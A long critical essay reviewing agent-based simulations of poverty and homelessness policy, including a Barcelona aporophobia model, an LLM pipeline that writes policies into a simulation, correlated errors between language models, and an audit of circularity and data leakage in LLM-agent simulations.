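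They wrote that they expected to provide evidence that aporophobia is "a brake for poverty reduction policies", but elsewhere they allowed that it might not turn out to be a main barrier. The website of the project, NOA-Poverty, also combines an open question with an expected result. The home page, *A Norm Optimisation Approach to tackle poverty*, asks whether less discrimination would help to reduce poverty, while the *Strategy* page lists the aim to "evidence impact that aporophobia has on poverty levels".

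The proposal lists five risks: a model without a sound basis, a biased model, irrelevant results, too little money and too little computing power. The team planned to guard against bias by surveying people from different regions, income levels and professions. This would have protected the model against an unrepresentative sample, but not against an expectation that the whole team shared.

Montes and colleagues dropped the attitude from the detailed design and chose to represent aporophobia only through laws, explaining that there was no established psychological research on bias against the poor to support including it. The reason was sensible, but the omission removed the mechanism that the project had set out to study. In the 2024 simulation, no agent dislikes or blames anybody, and no agent votes or otherwise influences which laws apply. The simulation therefore cannot show whether hostile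 attitudes keep people poor by blocking helpful laws.

Curto and colleagues had also planned to use the Shapley value, as in the tax model, to calculate how much each rule contributes to the result. The calculation needs only the results from the 64 combinations, but the 2024 paper doesn't report it. It would probably have shown how much of the contrast comes from the unemployment benefit and prison.

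### What the modellers concluded, and what they built next

The abstract of the 2024 paper says that the simulation provides evidence of a relationship between aporophobia and rising inequality, and that this paves the way for a new generation of policies. The conclusion is more modest. It calls the model a proof of concept that still needs a population that fully represents the real one, a wider range of policies, and results about homelessness, evictions and education. Aguilera (2025) gives a fairer picture of the study than the abstract does. In *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts*, a short summary of her doctoral research, she wrote that the model needs technical and conceptual refinements before it can be informative about the real world.

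A later framework, which Aguilera and colleagues published in 2025, replaces wealth as its measure with capabilities, the real opportunities that people have, following the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Their example is a bicycle, which gives people no extra freedom to move if they can't ride it, if the law forbids cycling, or if they live in deep snow. They also plan to look at housing, health, registration with the city and public spending, and to show the model to charities in focus groups. They want to use what homeless people have said about their own priorities, which could add information that the specialists lack.

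In Barcelona, people who have not registered as residents can get emergency treatment but not regular primary care, and people without an address have to register through social services. In *Barriers to Healthcare*, Aguilera, Curto and Osman (2025) simulated two equally sick homeless agents, one registered and one not. The agents learned by trial and error over 300 attempts. They earned 10 points for seeing a doctor or a social worker, lost 5 if they tried and failed, and lost 100 if they ended up in hospital.

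Both agents learned to recover. The registered agent needed two actions, both visits to the doctor, while the unregistered agent needed seven, five of them visits to the doctor. At 30 euros a visit, their care cost the health service 210 euros in total, compared with 120 euros if neither had needed to register.

The direction of this result follows from the rules, because an agent that must first meet a social worker twice will need more actions than one that can go straight to the doctor. The rules don't seem to account for its size. As published, they seem to require only two meetings and two visits, in which case the cost to the health service would be the same with or without the barrier. The entire extra cost of 90 euros comes from three further visits that the paper doesn't explain. These might be a real consequence of the barrier, but they might also reflect the scoring, since an agent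 earns 10 points for every visit and so has some reason to delay recovery.

The new measure captures what people mean by a barrier to healthcare better than the Gini coefficient captures what they mean by discrimination. It adds up the weights of the actions an agent can take, which the experts chose, and divides by the total weight of all the actions. For bodily health, the only action with a weight appears to be getting primary care, so the score is 0 while the law blocks primary care and 1 once it doesn't, regardless of the agent's health. The score will therefore always match a specialist's claim that the law deprives unregistered people of care.

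The modellers also cite studies of real homeless patients in which better access to primary care improved the treatment of chronic illness and reduced emergency visits and hospital admissions. If those patients had kept using emergency rooms as often as before, the specialists would have had to reconsider their views.

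## What changes when a language model writes the policy into the simulation?

The Barcelona team turned legal texts into code by hand. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that reuses the same simulated city, gave this job to a language model. As a result, the simulation that was supposed to measure how much a policy helps homeless people took the model's estimate of that effect as a premise.

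### From a policy text to a table of numbers

The study has five stages:

1. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, writes 40 dilemmas about homelessness for each of four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau) and ten "universal" ones that could arise anywhere. For each dilemma it proposes four policies, and it labels each policy with the human capabilities it restores, from Martha Nussbaum's list of ten. The researchers supply a hand-written Barcelona scenario as a template and review the output with experts.
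2. Two experts on homelessness for each city except Macau rank the four policies in ten local scenarios. They also rank policies in the universal ones.
3. Six language models, including GPT-4.1, choose and rank policies too.
4. For three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert preferred different policies, a second model, DeepSeek-R1, turns each preferred policy into changes to a table of numbers.
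5. The simulation runs ten times with the original table and ten times with the changed one. Each run has 80 agents and covers about two months in one-hour steps.

The table has 14 rows for needs and 11 columns for actions, and each number is a rating of how far an action satisfies a need. For a homeless agent, going to the grocery scores 1.0 for food, while going to a reception centre scores 0.5 for food and 0.7 for shelter. The agents use these numbers to decide what to do.

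In the first Barcelona scenario, a charity must recommend how the city should spend 24 million euros. The options are 92 homes made from shipping containers, permanent flats in cheaper suburbs, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, and a community land trust with 50 flats and urban farms. All four would house people, but living in a home is not one of the 11 actions available to a homeless agent. The agent can buy food, go to hospital, shop, have leisure time, study, sleep on the street, beg, steal food, steal clothes, visit a reception centre or go to prison. DeepSeek-R1 can only change the numbers for these actions, so it might represent a permanent flat by slightly improving the numbers for visiting a reception centre.

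Some of the original numbers are also odd. Sleeping on the street is the only action that satisfies the need for sleep. Begging scores 0.5 for employment, as much as education does, and stealing clothes scores as high for self-esteem as buying them.

### How much do the experts agree?

Le Coz and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and added the second expert for each city, which makes it possible to see how often two specialists prefer the same policy:

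| Scenarios | Experts share a top choice | GPT-4.1 shares an expert's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% on average |
| Johannesburg | 50% | 55% on average |
| South Bend | 20% | 50% on average |
| Universal | 33% on average | 20% (Johannesburg), 40% (Barcelona), 60% (South Bend) |

Two people picking at random from four policies would agree 25% of the time, so the experts agreed barely more often than chance on the universal scenarios. Their full rankings had an average correlation of 0.07 in those scenarios, on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed.

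Le Coz and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 often agrees with the experts at least as much as they agree with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in South Bend, tossing a coin before each scenario to decide which expert to copy would match them 60% of the time on average, more often than GPT-4.1 did. The samples are also small enough that a person guessing at random would match an expert in at least five of ten scenarios about 8% of the time.

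GPT-4.1 agreed most with the American expert on the universal scenarios, possibly because its training text contains more American writing about homelessness. Le Coz and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since the three experts may have different philosophies.

When a simulation is supposed to confirm expert judgement, disagreement between the experts is a bigger problem than the model's disagreement with them. The two South Bend experts picked different best policies in eight out of ten scenarios, so a simulation that always agreed with one would have contradicted the other in most of them.

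### GPT-4.1 chose among options it had written

The revised paper states that "there is no circularity in this evaluation", because writing four policies is a different task from ranking them. This is correct but incomplete. Writing four options does not determine which one GPT-4.1 will later prefer, and its choices differed from the experts' about half the time.

But the experts could rank only the policies that GPT-4.1 had written. If it left out the policy that a Johannesburg charity would want, no ranking could reveal the omission. GPT-4.1 may also have described some policies more persuasively than others, which could push its own later choices and the experts' in the same direction. Le Coz and colleagues recommend that future studies use realistic policies that experts propose in the local language.

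The labels matter too, because they classify values. Experts more often preferred policies labelled as restoring practical reason, which means being able to plan one's own life, or affiliation with other people. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies labelled as restoring life, bodily health or bodily integrity. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the expert chose grants to convert buildings into housing, while GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park. That example is convincing without any labels, but the overall pattern depends on labels that GPT-4.1 produced and people checked. The evidence for it would be stronger if experts had labelled the policies without seeing GPT-4.1's answers.

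In any case, the statement about circularity covers only the ranking task. The simulation is a separate step with a different problem.

### Did the policies help the simulated homeless people?

The simulation reports how well the homeless agents' needs are satisfied, from 0 to 1, in four categories. These are the changes compared with no policy:

| Scenario and policy | Physiological | Safety | Belonging | Self-esteem |
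|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.1's choice | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1, expert's choice | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3, GPT-4.1's choice | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3, expert's choice | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
| 5, GPT-4.1's choice | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5, expert's choice | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

Le Coz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's policies meet the needs of homeless people slightly better than the expert's.

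The gains in the safety column are all about 0.03, even though the six policies come from three different dilemmas. This is partly because safety was already about 0.957 without any policy, so it could rise by at most 0.044.

That starting point is hard to believe. In this model "safety" covers clothing, financial security, employment and education, so a value of 0.957 means that homeless people in Barcelona who receive no new help are almost completely satisfied with their money, work and schooling. A model that starts there can't show much about policies meant to improve these things.

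### The improvement was in the instructions

Le Coz and colleagues published the full prompt they gave DeepSeek-R1, which many studies don't do. Without it, nobody outside the team could tell where the gains come from.

The prompt tells the model to identify the needs "most improved by the policy", find the matching cells of the table, and change them. The model must make at least two to four changes, which should typically be between 0.01 and 0.03, or at most 0.02 where the table has a zero. It must never return the table unchanged. No step mentions needs that a policy might harm.

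According to the prompt, when an agent acts to satisfy a need, the program adds 0.7 times the number in the table to the agent's satisfaction, up to a maximum of 1. If DeepSeek-R1 raises a number by 0.03, each such action adds 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 more. The reported gains in safety, between 0.026 and 0.032, are of the same order, though they need not match exactly because satisfaction declines every hour and agents repeat their actions. The size of the benefit comes largely from a limit that the researchers chose before reading any particular policy.

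In the paper's appendix, the program adds the whole number from the table, without the factor of 0.7 or the maximum, so the same change would add 0.03. The original Barcelona model added half, which would give 0.015. In the prompt, agents choose an action by considering only their most urgent need, while the formula in the appendix adds up all their needs. Somebody would have to read the code to find out which version ran. The direct effect is positive in every version.

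Now suppose the city spends the 24 million euros on repainting its offices, a useless policy that a consultant describes as a programme for the homeless. DeepSeek-R1 still has to find the needs that the policy improves most and raise at least two numbers. Satisfaction will probably rise, as it would for a policy that works, so the likelihood ratio of a rise is close to 1.

The limit on the changes also doesn't depend on how much a policy does. A plan that houses a thousand people and a plan that hands out a thousand leaflets can each change a cell by up to 0.03. Le Coz and colleagues write in the prompt that small changes and hard caps produce "realistic policy impact curves". These restrictions prevent absurd jumps, but a smooth curve can still be unrealistic. Nobody compared these curves with the effects of a real policy on real people.

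DeepSeek-R1 might not follow some of its instructions, or might lower a number without being told to. The six changed tables would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't print them.

### An effect that the prompt did not ask for

The fall in belonging is the most interesting result, because nothing in the instructions specifies it. Under the expert's policy in the first scenario, belonging fell by 0.036, from 0.821 to 0.785, and in the fifth scenario it fell by 0.016. Both changes were statistically significant.

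This is probably an indirect effect. An agent can do only one thing per hour, so if one action becomes more attractive, the agent has less time for others. Leisure is the only action in the table that satisfies the need for friendship, with a value of 0.4. Suppose an agent's urgency is 0.5 for friendship and 0.28 for shelter, all its other needs are satisfied, and it adds up its needs as in the appendix. Leisure then scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200 and the reception centre scores 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.196, so the agent chooses leisure. If a policy raises the centre's value for shelter from 0.70 to 0.73, the centre's score becomes 0.204, and the agent goes there instead. If this happens repeatedly over two months, a tiny improvement in shelter can noticeably reduce friendship.

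In a real city, a programme that fills people's days with appointments may leave them lonelier, and a charity that saw this result might want to ask its clients about it. In the simulation, though, the effect depends on a table in which people make no friends at a reception centre or in a class, an assumption that anyone who has run a reception centre could dispute.

There are also more mundane explanations. DeepSeek-R1 may have lowered a number in one of the belonging rows, or ties in the table may be responsible. Education and begging both score exactly 0.5 for financial security and for employment, so under the rule in the prompt, a change of 0.01 to either could make every agent switch from one to the other at once, though a difference that small wouldn't change a real person's habits. Because the paper states two rules for how agents choose, verification has to come first here.

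### Did GPT-4.1's policies do better than the expert's?

The paper's statistical tests don't resolve this question, because they compare each policy only with no policy. Two policies can both beat that baseline and be equally effective.

The published averages and spreads allow a rough comparison. In the third scenario the two policies are practically indistinguishable. Their largest difference, 0.003 in belonging, is less than half its standard error. In the first scenario GPT-4.1's policy leads by 0.057 in belonging, about nine standard errors, and in the fifth by 0.030, about six. It also leads by smaller amounts in the other categories. So the missing test would probably have favoured GPT-4.1 in two of the three scenarios.

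This is a real difference between simulations, but the ten runs for each policy appear to share a single changed table, so they don't show what would have happened if DeepSeek-R1 had read the same policy again and picked other cells. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with rules given to LLM agents as sentences. Testing a single sentence measures only the effect of that wording under the model's own prior beliefs. The paper proposes writing the rule in several ways, estimating the effect for each, and reporting the standard deviation of these estimates divided by the square root of their number. With nine wordings and a standard deviation of 0.03, this uncertainty would be 0.01. It can't be calculated from one wording, and the homelessness study seems to have used only one per policy.

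The comparison is also biased against the experts. They tended to prefer policies that restore practical reason, which has no row in the table, while GPT-4.1's preferred goals, such as food, shelter and health, do. Le Coz and colleagues adopt Nussbaum's capabilities because they want to go beyond material needs, but the simulation measures needs in the categories of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, which the paper presents as the contrasting approach. A policy that gives people a say in running their own hostel can appear in the table only as "freedom" or "status", if it appears at all.

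The two-month horizon has a similar effect. In the first scenario, the planners expect residents to move into the container homes within eighteen months. A simulation that stops after two months would end before many of them had moved. It would also miss any policy benefits that take years to appear.

When DeepSeek-R1 expressed these six policies in a vocabulary of 14 needs and 11 actions, GPT-4.1's choices came out slightly ahead. That could be because they are better policies or because they are easier to express in that vocabulary, so I think the result is best read as being about translation.

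### Is automatic translation still worth having?

Le Coz and colleagues have a reasonable case for having a language model write policies into the simulation. Their benchmark contains 170 scenarios and 680 policies, and converting each one by hand would take experts a great deal of time. Hand conversion isn't neutral either, because modellers seldom write down why they chose a particular number. Having a language model make every agent's decisions instead is expensive and much harder to inspect. In their pipeline, somebody who doubts a result can trace it from the policy text to the changed cells, then to what the agents did, and finally to the change in satisfaction.

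The traceable chain is an advantage. If DeepSeek-R1 had raised the reception centre's number for friendship from 0 to 0.02, a social worker could look at that cell and say whether the change makes sense. But a trace only helps if somebody examines it, and few people will check two to four cells for each of 680 policies translated by a machine. An error in the prompt also affects all the translations in the same direction.

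Lawyers and programmers have more experience with a related task, turning legislation into executable rules. Governments are interested because it could help them administer benefits faster. A report hosted by Digital Government Hub describes four experiments that used language models to translate American food-assistance and Medicaid rules into code.

Errors in this kind of translation are often hard to see. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on several attempts to have a language model turn statements into code. When the model invented a function, the error was easy to catch because the program would not run. Three other translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One contained a check that always passed because it tested nothing, and another ignored distance and altitude. These errors were noticed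 only while the paper was being written. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tested a language model on Article 6 of the European data-protection law, which sets out when it is lawful to process personal data. The model recovered much of the article's structure, but it also simplified or added things in ways that changed the scope of key terms. Both papers conclude that people have to check the output.

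Code based on a law is easier to check than the table of needs. A statute defines who qualifies for a benefit, so a lawyer can compare the code with the text, and officials keep records of who received it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) uses such outside records to grade rules about which Korean firms count as small or medium-sized. No document gives the amount that a land trust with urban farms adds to a homeless person's self-esteem per visit. DeepSeek-R1 has to invent that number, so its "translation" of the policy is a forecast of the policy's effect.

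### Would a different model catch the mistakes?

Using separate models for separate jobs is a safeguard only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. GPT-4.1 wrote and chose the policies, and DeepSeek-R1, from another company in another country, assigned numbers to them. If their mistakes differed, DeepSeek-R1's numbers would sometimes fail to support a bad choice by GPT-4.1. But if both have learned from similar text that, say, monitored car parks make people feel safe, and this is wrong, DeepSeek-R1 will write GPT-4.1's mistake into the simulation.

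Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent models, and the second is the extra overlap. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The copying model of evidence gives the same expression, with the copying rate c in place of ρ. When two sources are equally accurate, the correlation of their errors therefore equals the copying rate, even if neither has seen the other's answers. Researchers can estimate this correlation whenever the right answers are known.

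Suppose both models say that a policy is harmful, and the probability of harm was 0.5 beforehand. One model's verdict would raise it to 0.80. If the correlation is the same for true and false claims, the agreement of both has this effect:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong about a harmless policy | Probability of harm after both agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.94 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 0.89 |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 0.88 |
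| 0.56 | 13.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.80 |

Researchers have measured the middle values. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did much of the groundwork in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using several hundred models and two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

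More recent models have not escaped this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers to the same 400 questions. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts k equally correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

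effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For these three it gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the overlap in their errors. DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of the translator in the homelessness study, was one of the two judges whose errors overlapped most with the others'. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones on the same questions, so their errors also overlapped, but less than the models' did.

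Taking a majority vote among models doesn't fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

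Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that rate rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak models were much less correlated, at 0.07. But a majority vote of six strong judges and five weaker ones was still slightly less accurate than a vote of the three strong models alone, 91.5% against 93.3%.

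All these tests use questions with accepted answers. Models' errors could be more or less correlated when they forecast the effects of homelessness policies, and nobody can calculate that correlation without knowing what the policies do. The homelessness benchmark gives only a hint. Apart from the smallest model, the language models chose the same policy as one another 70% to 80% of the time, much more often than the experts did. This agreement is about preferences, so it doesn't show that the models share errors, but it suggests that a second model would rarely have rejected the first one's choice.

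Models don't always agree. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank people in need of homelessness services, using real data. The rankings varied a lot between models and between runs of the same model, and they had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with the scores that officials use. So models may give similar answers about which policies sound good in general but inconsistent answers about individual cases. This inconsistency lowers the correlation between models, but only by adding noise, which doesn't help a policy team.

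The worst arrangement also has a language model judge the outcome. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade other models' answers and found that these judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake. The homelessness study avoids this by using a number and a statistical test to decide the result. If a team had one model label a policy as good for dignity, a second write it into the simulation, and a third rate the residents' dignity from their simulated diaries, all three could make the same mistake.

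Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake. The same test would work on DeepSeek-R1. A researcher could give it one policy that opens the reception centre for four more hours a day and another that closes it four hours earlier, then check whether satisfaction rises under both. It might well do so, since the prompt requires improvements every time. Passing the test would not prove that the model translates policies correctly, because it could be consistently wrong about reception centres without contradicting itself.

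## Do agents driven by language models supply independent evidence?

In the homelessness study, language models chose the policies and wrote them into a table, but hand-written rules determined what the simulated people did. Many modellers now use a language model for that too, which looks like a way to avoid circularity.

Suppose a team wants to know what people do after being fined for sleeping in the street. A modeller who writes the rules by hand has to decide whether a fined person begs, moves to another district or goes to a shelter, and may share the specialists' beliefs. An LLM agent makes that choice without a rule from anyone on the team. It might do something the team never considered, such as sleeping by day and walking around at night. If inequality then rises in the simulation, the team can say that nobody programmed that result.

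The team still writes the instructions, which can determine the outcome. Even with neutral instructions, the language model may recognise the experiment and reproduce an ending from its training text. It may also have learned the experts' opinion from that text. Any of these would make the simulation tend to agree with the experts even where they are wrong.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measured how often published simulations dictate their outcome or give away what they are testing. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, searched four databases, and found 576 studies of interacting LLM agents in 350 papers written between December 2022 and May 2026. They checked each study against six criteria, whose initials make up the name:

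| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ, for example in age, personality or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics that the researchers supply | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
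| Unawareness | Most language models can't infer from the instructions what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with another model | 36.1% |

91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion, and only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six. The percentages in the table leave out studies that did not report enough information to judge. Since those studies are probably worse on average, the researchers treat the percentages as upper limits.

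In a test of unawareness, six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were given each study's instructions and asked what the experiment was and how it should turn out. The models identified the aim in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 95% for bargaining experiments, many of which copy famous laboratory games, but only 8% for simulations of how crowds move. A model may not recognise a simulation of a new by-law in a particular city, since it isn't a famous experiment. But if the instructions describe a rough sleeper and a fine, it isn't hard to guess what the researchers expect.

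An earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers had a recognition rate of 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of papers, so the models alone may not explain the difference between the two rates.

The same six models judged whether the instructions steered the agents towards the expected result, and flagged 50.6% of them. This figure is less certain than the recognition rate because it depends on how much influence a judge counts as steering. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the instructions and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was moderate, with an average of 0.49 and a range of 0.24 to 0.61 across the models. The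 models often counted descriptions of an agent's personality as steering, whereas the human judges thought these were necessary for a varied population. The true share of steered studies may therefore be lower than 50.6%.

Recognition is also an imperfect measure, because a model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays a part in it. To find out whether recognition or steering affects the results, researchers have to change the instructions and rerun the simulations.

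### What happened with different instructions

The PIMMUR researchers did this for five simulations. One of them studied how false news spreads among 30 agents. Its instructions included a statement that humans often show confirmation bias, the habit of believing whatever fits one's existing views, and that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". With this line, an average of 56% of the agents believed the false story after 20 rounds, compared with 33% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 11.5 to 35.1 percentage points, and a gap remained when the researchers reworded the prompts.

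An expert who believed that confirmation bias spreads false news would have found support in the original simulation, but much of that support came from one sentence in the prompt. The lower figure without that sentence isn't necessarily a better estimate for humans, because the agents then often demanded independent verification before accepting a claim, which many people don't do. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* notes that agents in earlier studies tended to reject false claims, often because of safety filters. Removing the modeller's influence therefore still leaves the influence of the company that trained the model.

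Another simulation tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relations among three people settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original instructions told each of three agents who liked whom, then asked whether its opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. About 61% of the outcomes were balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the PIMMUR researchers gave the agents different personalities and made them work out one another's relations by talking, the share of balanced outcomes fell to 34%.

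The agents' references to Heider are good evidence that they had recognised the theory. But the fall from 61% to 34% doesn't measure the effect of recognition alone, because the new version also took information away from the agents. Someone who doesn't know that two friends dislike each other has no reason to take sides, so real people might also produce fewer balanced outcomes here. Ignorance can't explain the whole fall, though, because some agents noticed that two of their friends were enemies and kept both friendships.

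Two more results weakened when the prompts were changed. In a version of the telephone game, 15 agents were instructed to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The message lost its meaning faster without those words. In a study of herd behaviour, the original prompt included how many others had chosen each answer. Agents changed their own answers less often when they had to discover the others' opinions in conversation.

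The fifth result survived. In this simulation, agents join a social network one at a time and choose up to three friends. The original prompt showed newcomers how many friends each member already had, and a few members became extremely popular. In the new version, newcomers talked to every member and chose based on their impressions. A few members still became extremely popular, and the statistical shape of the network was similar. With only 300 agents, the test could have missed a moderate difference in shape, but the pattern clearly didn't depend on showing newcomers the friend counts.

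The researchers picked these five simulations because their code was published, they were said to resemble human behaviour, and they broke the rule on control or on awareness. The researchers also ran the simulations on older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The results show that such faults can produce or inflate a finding, but not how many of the 576 studies have findings that would disappear if the faults were fixed.

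Not every instruction about behaviour makes a study circular. The PIMMUR researchers allow modellers to create selfish agents to study what selfish people do. By the same reasoning, a team studying how resentful people react to a fine may tell an agent that it resents the police. The same instruction would be circular if the team wanted to know whether the fine causes resentment.

### Did the agents develop a convention or recall one?

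In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published an experiment in which language models seemed to develop a social convention by themselves. The program repeatedly paired agents at random from a population. Each agent picked one of several options, such as the letter F or J. If both picked the same one, each gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. Each agent saw its own past rounds but nothing about the rest of the population. Eventually the whole population picked the same option without being instructed to.

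In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections. One was that the program itself encourages agreement. When two agents match, the code reduces each agent's list of options to the one that matched, which makes later matches on that option more likely.

Barrie and Törnberg's other objection was data leakage, where the answer to a test is already in a model's training text. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a choice after a match as the best move. Many also predicted that everybody would end up with the same choice. The agents might have been coordinating as people do, or reproducing what their training text said about people in such games. Barrie and Törnberg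 argue that the output would look the same either way.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that cutting down the list is a standard part of the game and only explains why a pair sticks with its choice. They were asking how pairs that have settled on different letters come to share one. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and every response was one opponent. For two players, the best strategy is to keep whatever worked first. But if every agent in a population did that, some would stay with F and others with J, and the population would never agree.

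They also pointed to results that their critics had hardly discussed. Agents with no preference between two options when tested alone could form populations that favoured one of them, and which one depended on the language model. Small groups of agents that never changed their choice could overturn an established convention, whereas an agent that just followed the textbook strategy would have stayed with the majority.

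The agreement itself is weak evidence that the agents behave like people. The payoffs, the shrinking lists and the models' knowledge of such games all make agreement more likely, so it might well have appeared even if language models and people form conventions in different ways. The reply is more convincing about the collective preference, because an agent could not have learned from a textbook which of two arbitrary letters a population will choose.

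But Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this preference as apparently specific to language models. Although the modellers did not build it in, it isn't evidence about humans. The effect of committed minorities comes closer to being such evidence, because it matched earlier experiments with people. Those experiments had already been published, but agents that act as if they have a single opponent would find it hard to use the results.

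Flint Ashery and colleagues agree that leakage can ruin other experiments. In early 2024, they informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most of the models cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

### When the training text contains the experts' opinion

Policy simulations face a less obvious form of leakage. A language model that plays a rough sleeper who has been fined has probably learned from charity reports, court cases and academic papers about people whose fines pushed them further into debt. The specialists have read many of the same texts and may have written some of them. If the simulated person falls into debt, the result could reflect a well-established fact or an assumption the texts share. The team can't prevent this leakage by writing neutral instructions or hiding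 the specialists' verdict from the model.

If the model's training text includes ten good studies of fines, its answer may summarise them quite well. But if the specialists based their verdict on the same ten studies, the simulation adds little to it.

The balance of the training text also affects how well a model simulates different groups. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes cultural bias to training data that are mostly English and Western, and cites comparisons in which models did better in American contexts than in Japanese or South African ones. If little has been published about rough sleepers in a city, a model may fill the gap with what it has learned about rough sleepers elsewhere.

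The PIMMUR paper suggests using models trained only on old text. One of these, Talkie-13B, was trained on nothing written after 1930, so it can't have learned Heider's theory, which dates from 1946. Such models would help with simulations of famous experiments, but less with simulations of policies towards the poor, because text from before 1930 already contained strong opinions about vagrants.

### Agents with assigned values

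Modellers who study values often write them into the agents' prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, tested how assigned values affect a small community. Their 25 agents, all run by GPT-4o, share three factories. Every day each agent chooses where to work and may explore, send messages, give resources away or attack another agent. Each agent consumes about one unit of resources a day and disappears if it runs out.

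The researchers took ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and strengthened or removed them one at a time. When they removed benevolence from all the agents, the population quickly collapsed. When they strengthened the desire for power, the population stayed low. Removing respect for tradition surprisingly produced a brief boom. The population size changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, but strengthening the desire for power had this effect only when it was done to about three quarters of them.

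Agents without benevolence treat one another worse because they are instructed to, so this result is hardly a discovery. The thresholds and the boom are not in the instructions, but they do depend on the rules of the simulated world. The production formula keeps the three factories' combined output below 25 units a day, while 25 agents need about 25. Unless merging factories changes this, the community can't support its original population, whatever its values. Benevolence might matter less to survival in a richer world, so a team that wanted to confirm that kindness keeps communities alive could improve its chances by making food scarce.

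Zhang and colleagues draw conclusions about communities of language models. To apply such results to people, modellers would also need evidence that an agent with an assigned value behaves like a person who holds it.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models. They first used prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a short description of the value. In people, some values tend to go together and others conflict. The models' answers had a similar structure, with an average similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

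The researchers also compared the links between values and behaviour in models with those in people. Averaged over the models, the two sets of links correlated at 0.78 for a game about giving to charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.45 for the choice of charitable causes and 0.39 for a scale of helpfulness.

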